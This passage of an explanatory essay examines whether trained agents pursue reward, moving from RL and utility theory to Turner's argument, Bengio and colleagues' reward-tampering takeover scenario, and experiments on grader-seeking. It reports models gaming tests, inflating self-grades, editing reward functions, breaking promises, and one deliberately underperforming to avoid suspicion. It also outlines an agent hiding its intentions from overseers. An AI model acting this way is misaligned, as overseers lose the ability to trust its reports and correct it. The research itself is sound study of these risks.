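# Whether behaviour has a single optimisation target: reward, competing motives and the common currency of value

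## What reward, value, policy and utility mean

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns from it to act differently next time. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. Both groups often say that such an agent "maximises reward". Economists use similar language when they say that people maximise utility. Both statements suggest that behaviour has a single optimisation target, one quantity that everything the agent does serves to increase.

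Suppose a rat that has gone a day without food or water is placed midway between a heap of seeds and a dish of water, and it goes to the water. Drinking may have had the higher value for it, thirst may have overridden hunger, or the rat may just usually turn right, where the water happened to be. Only the first explanation involves a quantity that applies to both seeds and water, and watching the rat once can't show which explanation is correct.

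### Once round the loop

The standard setup comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The rat's state is where it stands, where the seeds and water are, and how hungry and thirsty it is. The agent picks an action, and one step later the environment returns a new state and a reward. A learning rule then uses the reward to change the agent.

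Sutton and Barto count an animal's muscles and sense organs as part of its environment, along with the machinery that computes reward, even though these are all parts of its body. They treat anything the agent can't change at will as outside the agent. Wireheading, in which an agent finds a way to act on the reward signal itself instead of on what the signal was meant to track, would break the assumption that the agent can't change its reward at will.

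A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. For each state, it assigns a probability to each available action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. If the rat goes to the water seven times in ten when it is both hungry and thirsty, its policy assigns "water" a probability of 0.7 in that state.

The reward signal is the number that arrives after one action. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

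$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) interprets it as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

Sutton and Barto set an exercise with a discount rate of $\gamma = 0.5$ and the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. Suppose the −1 is the penalty for crossing open ground and the other four are mouthfuls of seed. The return is easiest to calculate backwards, since each return equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return after it. The last mouthful gives 2. One step earlier the return is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and at the start −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. Staying put, with no reward at all, has a return of 0, so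 crossing is better. With $\gamma = 0$ only the −1 counts, so staying put is better. Crossing becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.26. Two agents with identical rewards can therefore have opposite best actions, so "it maximises reward" is an incomplete description unless the horizon is also specified.

A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state, if the agent follows a particular policy from then on. In practice a learning agent has only an estimate of it. Value and reward can differ. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. Leaving square A earns a reward of 10, but A has a value of only 8.8 because the move takes the agent to a square where it will probably hit the edge. Leaving square B earns a reward of 5,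 and B has a value of 5.3. A different policy would give different values even if the rewards stayed the same.

That leaves the update. Many learning rules work with the temporal-difference error, the gap between the return the agent predicted and the reward plus new prediction it then meets:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the old state and $V(s')$ that of the new one. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the case of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese, with a reward of 1. At first the sound predicts nothing, so the error is 1 and the estimated value of the sound goes up. If the estimate rises all the way to 1, the next piece of cheese produces an error of 0. The reward hasn't changed, but the learning rule has nothing left to correct. Policy gradient methods take a more direct route and adjust the action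 probabilities themselves, in proportion to the reward that followed.

### Utility

Economists and philosophers derive utility from preferences. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes ordinal from cardinal utility functions. In an ordinal function, only the order of the numbers matters. If a rat prefers water to seeds and seeds to an empty corner, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent its preferences as well as 100, 1 and 0 do. In a cardinal function, the differences between the numbers matter too.

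The distinction matters when outcomes depend on chance, because averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers are only ordinal, relabelling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order while raising the second gamble's average to 5, which makes the second look better.

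In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to derive cardinal utilities. To apply their method to the rat, an experimenter would offer it a choice between seeds for certain and a lever that sometimes gives water and otherwise nothing, and vary the odds until the rat had no preference. If the rat had no preference when the lever gave water three times in four, seeds would get 0.75 on a scale where the empty corner is 0 and water is 1. A scale that gave the empty corner 1, seeds 4 and water 5 would do equally well, because the relative spacing is the same.

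The method works only if the agent's preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, in plain words, are these:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: an agent that ranks water at least as high as seeds, and seeds at least as high as an empty corner, also ranks water at least as high as the corner. (An agent that went round in a circle could pay for one trade after another and end up where it began, only poorer.)
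3. Continuity: if seeds rank between water and the corner, then some gamble between water and the corner is exactly as good as seeds. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers one option to another, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over gambles meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average, the expected utility, ranks the gambles as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

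In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a well-known way in which people break the fourth condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, option one pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket, while option two pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people choose option one. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose option two. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Plenty of people see nothing irrational in this pair of choices, but those who make it aren't maximising the expected utility of money.

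The theorem shows that an agent that meets the conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The agent need not do so explicitly, as the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* notes. Applying the conditions to animals depends on what counts as a preference. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while some economists take it to be the choice itself. On the economists' view, a rat automatically satisfies completeness because it always has to do something, so its behaviour could violate only the other three conditions.

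Murphy treats choosing a policy to maximise expected summed reward as one instance of maximising expected utility. The utility in that case is the return over a whole history, and a single reward doesn't behave like a utility. Adding a constant to every utility changes no preference, but adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. For example, an agent in a maze might receive a reward of −1 for each step until it escapes, with no discounting. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, each step inside gives a reward of 1, and the best policy is never to leave. In a task that has no end, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises all values by $c/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and leaves their ranking unchanged.

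### Three readings of a reward function

A reward function is the rule that says how much reward each state or action brings. People mean three different things by it.

- Signal: it produces the numbers that a learning rule uses to change the agent.
- Target: it states what the agent itself is trying to obtain.
- Description: it is an observer's summary of the agent's choices, a set of numbers that those choices would maximise.

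Sutton and Barto describe reward both as a signal from the environment and as the thing the agent seeks to maximise. Their reward hypothesis treats all goals as reward maximisation. It is also common in cognitive science to treat reward as a target. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes influential theories in which decision-makers treat expected outcomes as incentives according to a reward function. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard theory uses a single number both to teach the agent and as the agent's goal, whereas in natural agents the teaching signal and the goal differ.

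Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* contains a useful test, in which an agent chooses between reward without the task and the task without reward. If the agent reliably takes the reward, Turner calls it a reward optimiser. For the rat, the choice could be between a lever that triggers the brain's reward signal but delivers no food, and seeds that for once trigger no signal. If reward is the rat's target, it presses the lever. If reward is only a signal, the rat does whatever its past learning has built into it, so a rat that grew up on seeds probably eats them. The description reading makes no prediction, because the observer waits for the choice and then writes it into the reward function. This fails only if the rat's choices are inconsistent with one another.

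The test has to measure the rat's first choice after it learns what the lever does. Before then, the rat can't choose the lever for the reward. Once it has pressed a few times, its pressing has been reinforced, so the signal reading also predicts that it will press again. The target and signal readings can both be true, because a reward optimiser might have become one through reward's effect on its learning.

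### Four things called "the target"

Much disagreement about what agents maximise comes from people using "target" for different things. In another of Sutton and Barto's exercises, the designer's goal differs from the return the robot is meant to maximise. The designer wants the robot to escape from a maze quickly, and gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot never improves, because every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. A robot that wanders until it finds the exit already gets the highest possible return.

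| Meaning of "target" | The maze robot | The hungry, thirsty rat |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Escape at any speed | Whatever sets off the brain's reward signal |
| What the agent represents and pursues | Perhaps the exit, perhaps nothing | Perhaps the water dish |
| What an observer's best-fitting model maximises | Whatever numbers fit its recorded routes | Perhaps a weighted sum of food and water |
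| What a designer or evolution selected for | Fast escape | Surviving offspring |

Designers often fail to separate what they want from what they reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions tend to mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to reach them. Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even if it loses the game.

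It is equally unsafe to infer that agents pursue whatever they were selected for. Turner notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not thereby produce animals that aim at it. This example refutes the general inference but leaves open whether agents in a particular case pursue what they were selected for.

An animal might represent how good an outcome is in itself, or only how good it is to take a certain action. For example, a rat that gets water by turning right could assign a high value to turning right without representing water. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither kind of representation fully accounts for where an agent's values lie.

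### Drives and control systems

In Sutton and Barto's scheme, states and actions can be long lists of numbers, but a reward is always a single number. The rat needs both food and water, so something must put the two on one scale before learning starts. For an artificial agent, the designer sets that scale. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, so one rescue cancels out three cans. Nobody set such an exchange rate for the rat, and researchers dispute whether its brain contains one, partly because they disagree about what would count as a common currency.

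A drive, such as hunger or thirst, pushes behaviour towards meeting one particular need. A control system selects actions by its own method. For example, planning works out where each action leads, while habit repeats actions that were rewarded in the same situation before. A Pavlovian response is a more or less fixed reaction to a cue, such as approaching a light that has often come on before food. Drives and control systems are both motivational sources because each can push the agent in its own direction, but they produce different conflicts.

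A rat that is hungry and thirsty, and plans its route, has two competing drives and one control system. Even when a rat is only hungry, its control systems can conflict. Out of habit it would go left, where the seeds have always been, but by planning it would go right, where it saw someone put the seeds this morning. An exchange rate between food and water can't resolve this conflict, because both actions are aimed at getting food. Arbitration, the process that determines which control system's action the rat carries out, resolves it. The two kinds of conflict can also occur together. A rat may be thirstier than it is hungry and plan a route to the water, but still end up at the seeds because the habitual response was quicker. An observer who saw only where it arrived could easily conclude that it preferred food.

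## How reward shapes a trained agent, and when the agent comes to pursue it

Policy gradient methods show most clearly what a reward signal does to an agent, because one equation describes the whole effect. Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target is largely an interpretation of that equation.

### The policy-gradient update

Suppose an agent makes the same choice again and again, between actions A and B, and gets one reward each time. It stores an adjustable number for each action, $h_A$ and $h_B$. Engineers call these numbers preferences, though they aren't preferences over outcomes in the economist's sense. The policy turns them into probabilities:

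$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{h_A}}{e^{h_A} + e^{h_B}}$$

Only the gap between the two numbers matters. If they are equal, the agent picks each action half the time.

The designer wants the expected reward, $J = \pi(A)\,r(A) + \pi(B)\,r(B)$, to go up, so the learning rule should find the slope of $J$ with respect to each preference and take a small step uphill. That slope is the sum of $r(a)\nabla\pi(a)$ over both actions. The agent can't calculate it, because it only sees the reward for the action it took. But $\nabla\pi(a)$ equals $\pi(a)\nabla\log\pi(a)$, which gives the slope another form:

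$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

Each action's term now carries the weight $\pi(a)$, so the sum is an average over the actions that the agent actually takes. A single try therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the slope. After action $a$ and reward $r$, the rule is

$$\Delta h = \alpha \, r \, \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the agent took A, the slope of $\log\pi(A)$ is $1-\pi(A)$ for $h_A$ and $-\pi(B)$ for $h_B$.

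Suppose the two actions start out equally likely, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent takes A and receives a reward of 1. Then $h_A$ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and $h_B$ falls by 0.05. The gap is now 0.1, and the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or about 0.525. If the agent takes A again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.549. This method is called REINFORCE. PPO, which developers often use on language models, is a more elaborate method of the same kind. In longer tasks, the return replaces the single reward, and the weights of a neural network replace the two preferences.

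The rule uses reward only to multiply a change whose direction depends on the action taken and the current policy. If the first reward had been 10, the probability of A would have jumped to 0.731. A reward of −1 would have reversed the change, lowering the probability to 0.475, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. The rule doesn't require the agent to observe or predict the reward. If the designer switched the reward off after training, this agent would go on choosing exactly as before.

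The rule also doesn't use rewards that the agent never collects. Suppose there is an action C, seizing the button that delivers reward, with a reward of 1,000. As long as the agent never takes C, the 1,000 never enters any update. C's probability can still change for reasons unrelated to its reward. It has to fall when A's rises, and in a network whose actions share weights, it could rise as a side effect of learning something else.

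### Turner's argument

In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the press, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Later the AI comes to understand that the button causes the updates, and it could seize the button. Turner questions why it would, since its training has never strengthened a computation like "do this because it gets the button pressed" on which it could base that decision. The AI also has a reason not to seize the button, because doing so would strengthen button-seizing and turn it into a system that leaves rubbish on the floor, a bad outcome by its current standards.

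One reply is that convergence theorems prove certain learning algorithms end up with the best policy for their reward function. Turner answers that the theorems hold only under conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action, which would soon destroy a real agent. If the theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, even if they had never tried it.

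Training favours aiming at anything that goes along with reward as much as it favours aiming at reward itself. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. This answers another reply, that training must favour agents that aim at reward because it keeps whatever gets high reward.

This refutes the claim that agents trained on reward pursue reward by definition. As a forecast it is weaker, since it depends on what the agent is already computing when the rewards arrive. Turner allowed in 2022 that capable agents would probably acquire some secondary interest in reward, and in 2023 added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. (A model-free method doesn't use a model of what its actions lead to.)

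Turner has since withdrawn one step of the argument, which was that an agent early in training knows nothing of reward and so has no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. A language model, however, has read a great deal about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. The update rule shows how much difference this knowledge makes. Suppose a model reasons about what its grader will reward in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. If we treat the two styles of reasoning as actions A and B, keep the learning rate at 0.1 as before, and assume every update equals its average, then after about 1,800 attempts the model would reason about the grader more than half the time. This would take about 17 million attempts if the model started with such reasoning in one attempt in a million, and would never happen if it started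 with none.

### The best reward to train with

If a reward function were simply a statement of the goal, the designer's own goal would be the natural thing to reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto studied in 2009 whether it is also the best thing to reward. In what researchers call the optimal-reward problem, the designer has a measure $M$ of how well the agent does and looks for the reward function that produces the best agent by that measure:

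$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,M \mid \text{agent trained on } r\,]$$

Their test world, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The designer cares only about how many steps the agent spends fed. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, report the reward function that performed best in that work:

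| State of the agent | Designer's measure | Best training reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The small difference between the first two rows rewards the agent for drinking, which the designer doesn't value in itself. This reward helps because an agent rewarded only for eating has to complete the whole sequence of drinking, walking and eating by chance before it learns anything.

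In 2023 Booth and colleagues asked whether a good reward function stays good when the learning algorithm changes. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for a version of this world, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Then they changed the discount rate or the learning rate and ranked the reward functions again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order. One function gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 in every other state. With a discount rate of 0.8, its agents spent between 87,000 and 102,000 steps fed over the whole of training, compared with between 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99.

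Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, most pairs of rankings were uncorrelated. For PPO and a related method called A2C, however, the best reward function was the designer's measure itself, so the best training reward doesn't always differ from the goal.

The same team watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design rewards for this world. Most (83%) judged how good each state was and gave better states higher rewards. One participant gave hungry and thirsty −1, hungry but not thirsty 0.3, fed but thirsty −0.35, and fed and not thirsty 1. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent at the water usually collects 0.3 a step, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. Only 47% of participants produced a reward function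 that still encoded the task when food and water were in opposite corners.

These designers treated reward as a utility function over states, while the algorithm added it up. The results support the signal reading for designers, since a reward function works as one more training setting, and its merit depends on the others. They don't show what a trained agent pursues, because an agent trained on the odd-looking numbers in the table could in principle have come to care about those numbers.

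### Planners, and the case for reward as a target

Some algorithms do use reward, or a prediction of it, to choose actions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, simulates how the game could continue from the current position. At each simulated step it picks the move with the highest estimated value plus a bonus that encourages exploration. The values combine a trained network's prediction of the final reward with the results of quick simulated games, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A simpler case is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a second model, trained to predict human ratings, picks the one it scores highest. Both procedures search for high predicted reward, so the target reading fits them but not the two-action agent.

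Whether a planner would seize control of its reward depends on what it predicts. AlphaGo's simulations include the board and the rules of Go, but not the computer memory that holds the score. Suppose Turner's rubbish-collecting AI were a planner with a built-in scoring rule that gives 1 point for each piece of rubbish in the bin. The rule would give no points for seizing the button, so the AI would carry on tidying. A planner that instead predicted the signal it would receive would give that plan a very high score and carry it out. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, is a planner of this second kind. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that it resembles anything people will build.

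Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that real agents may get there anyway. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Training is a search through possible policies for one that maximises expected future reward.
2. The theory of reinforcement learning puts the reward mechanism beyond the agent's reach. For a general-purpose agent acting in the real world, the computer that stores its rewards is part of the environment.
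3. Under assumptions that they call mild, the policy with the highest long-run reward then takes over the mechanism and gives itself the maximum at every step.
4. An agent that understands how its training works could reach this conclusion without ever having tried it, since every past success came with a high number in a certain memory location.
5. People might stop it, so it would hide its intentions until it could prevent them.

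They compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and, once grown, works out that it can just take the fish.

Steps 2 and 3 concern the best possible policy, but step 4, the crucial one, concerns a policy that training actually produces. Two lessons, "do the task" and "get a high number into that location", fit the agent's history equally well because it has never met a case where they differ. Bengio and colleagues write of a "smart reward-motivated agent" that draws the second lesson, but that assumes training makes agents reward-motivated, which is the point in dispute. One of their own examples counts against that assumption. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had received reward only for collecting the coin, but had come to pursue the end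 of the level, where the coin had always been. The bear isn't a close parallel either, because it wanted fish before anyone trained it.

Training on varied tasks could make an agent more likely to pursue reward, as Turner also acknowledged. If an agent is trained to solve mazes, write sonnets and fix code, the skills specific to each task are strengthened only when that task comes up, whereas all the tasks could strengthen a habit of working out what earns reward.

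### Reward-seeking learned inside a policy

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objects that Turner's claim fails even when restricted to model-free methods, because a model-free method can train a network that itself learns from reward. In Branwen's example, the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no memory, which learns to pull the left lever. The experimenter then stops the training and swaps the rewards, and the network keeps pulling left. Even if training resumes, the network recovers slowly, because in the plain form of the update above a reward of 0 changes nothing, so the network has to pull right by chance before it can learn.

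Another version of the network has a memory, receives the history of its past rewards, and is trained by the same method through many swaps. When the experimenter freezes its weights and swaps the levers once more, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other, although no learning rule is acting on it.

There may be a reason for the number five. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the chance of a recent swap is 1 in 1,000. A miss is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so each miss multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Five misses in a row take the odds from 1 to 999 up to 1,024 to 999, just past even. (This ignores the chance of a further swap during those five pulls.) REINFORCE contains no model of levers or swaps, but it can produce a network that acts as if it had one, because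 such a network gets more reward.

Branwen's case shows that the type of outer algorithm doesn't settle what the trained policy pursues. It shows less about reward in Turner's sense. With levers, getting the reward is the whole task, so no choice of lever can distinguish pursuing reward from doing the task. Branwen points out that a crude rule, "switch after five misses", would behave the same way as the network. The network follows the reward number in its input. In training, that number always matched the one used in the updates, and nobody can say which of the two the network would follow if they differed.

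Researchers also create pressure towards reward by keeping the training methods that produce high-scoring systems and dropping the rest. In that sense the research field optimises for reward, although researchers also care about how much computing a method needs and how many kinds of task it can handle. This selection makes high-scoring systems likely but doesn't determine how they work, for the same reason that training an agent on a red goal doesn't determine whether it seeks the goal or the colour.

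The readings of reward therefore fit different algorithms to different degrees:

| Kind of algorithm | Which reading holds |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient, without memory or search | Signal. The agent does whatever past rewards have built into it |
| Value learning, such as Q-learning | Signal while learning. The agent then pursues its own estimate of return, which can be wrong about anything it hasn't tried |
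| Planning with a fixed scoring rule, such as AlphaGo | Target, in the sense of outcomes that the rule scores highly |
| Planning to maximise the incoming signal, such as AIXI | Target in the full sense, including seizing the mechanism |
| Network with memory, trained on changing rewards | Signal for the outer algorithm, possibly target for the policy it produces |
| Language model with later reinforcement learning | Signal during training. Whether reward is also a target depends on the model |

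### Different motives, same training behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to think about the last row, which they call the behavioural selection model. It starts from the patterns of thought that might drive an AI's behaviour and looks at which of them would, through the actions they cause, get themselves kept by training. According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, three broad families do well:

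- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some unrelated long-term goal and seek selection because it brings them the power to pursue it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to pay in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers straight into the code.

At their best, all three behave identically in training, and all three would cheat where cheating is rewarded. Later, a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, whereas a kludge would probably not carry out a strategy unlike anything in its training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and leads to well-rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. Neighbouring goals, such as seeking influence over how the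 AI behaves once it is in use, are plausible for the same two reasons.

The model explains why a training record isn't enough to identify a motive, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the three families. The follow-up post also acknowledges that it leaves out how an AI's motives might change when the AI reflects on them, which could be the main influence.

### Reward hacking in language models

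Language models often get high scores by means that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts classic grid-based safety tests into text for language models. The models reached high scores on the visible reward while doing worse on a hidden safety objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from newer systems. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

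Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into its code. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. Turner holds that nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay wasn't about. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely, imitating texts about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

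The distinction between being shaped by reward and pursuing it is sound. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) illustrates it with tests on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate, especially in summarising. When the experimenters disconnected the grades from the reward, the inflation shrank, though some overconfidence remained. The models' grades controlled their reward about as directly as an experiment could allow, yet the update rule would produce this result even if the models had no desire for reward, because it makes an action more likely when reward follows it, and giving a high grade was such an action.

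Turner also cites an earlier Anthropic experiment that led a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function, which it did in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Bengio and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that advanced models are capable of weak forms of reward tampering. Both descriptions are accurate, because eight cases are enough to show that a model can do this but far too few to show that it reliably prefers to.

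### Setting the grader against everyone else

A test in which pursuing reward and doing what people want lead to different actions would help. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built one by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents (memos, news articles, academic papers) that stated as fact what the grader rewards. The documents didn't describe how an AI responds. The team avoided putting the claim in the prompt, where a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

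A single false belief turned out not to be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. So the team trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader likes style $f$ and a rival authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, likes the opposite. In the other the tastes are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use $f$:

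$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{rival likes } f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, grew against every rival from early to late training. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

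The team then used honesty as the feature. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
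|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, perhaps because it had already assumed that graders reward finished work. The documents also made honesty more prominent generally, which probably explains why both of the early snapshot's figures fell well below its starting rate, so the gap is more informative than any single percentage. A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

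This comes closer to Turner's test than any of the reward-hacking evidence. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty and its developers wanted the task done, it gave up the task about nine times in ten. It chose reward without the task over the task without reward, although a model that simply valued honesty would do the same. But the other copy broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader's preference changed, which counts against that explanation because a model that valued honesty for itself wouldn't do so. In a separate transcript, which the team says it hand-picked, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

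Turner has published three conditions for conceding the forecast. An AI would have to choose reward without completing the task in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning would have to have produced the tendency, and the AI would have to act on the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored rewards or deceiving whatever assigns them. The o3 results bear on the first two conditions but don't meet the third, because the late snapshot did what it believed would score well without interfering with the scoring. An episode in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model comes closer to meeting it. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But one episode can't establish a reliable tendency.

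The last condition is also stricter than Turner's original definition, under which a person who chose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself would count as a reward optimiser without tampering with anything. By that definition, the late o3 snapshot is a plausible candidate, at least on some coding tasks. Because the definition concerns what an agent reliably chooses, it would also include a model that seeks high scores only to avoid being retrained. But Turner claimed in the 2022 essay that agents won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate seeking reward as an end from seeking it as a means.

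Their other experiments test whether reward hacking is evidence about motives. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, agree with Turner that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may have learned a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering what the grader rewards, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as honest work is rewarded. But the two went together in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing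 tests wouldn't explain the change. The training that taught these two models to cheat also made them more responsive to the grader in general.

The o3 result has several limits. It comes from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks, before the safety training that a released model would get. The document training may also have altered the models in ways nobody checked. To validate the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of four task sets the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The growth of the gaps over o3's training is harder to explain away than the size of any one gap, since biased documents would have affected the early and late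 snapshots alike.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic has found related signs inside its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence that the representation helps produce rewarded behaviour, which written reasoning alone can't establish. A model could still use what it knows about the grader to work out what the task requires, as a student might read a marking scheme to understand a question.

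## Reward functions as descriptions of behaviour

Economists adopted the description reading, in which the numbers only summarise an agent's choices, long before anyone trained a machine on rewards. In the 1930s and 1940s Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference, which derives people's preferences from what they choose. If a shopper who can afford either apples or pears takes the apples, the economist records a preference for apples and doesn't need to know what the shopper was thinking. Engineers later developed inverse reinforcement learning to infer reward functions from behaviour. With both methods, far too many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

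### Acting as if

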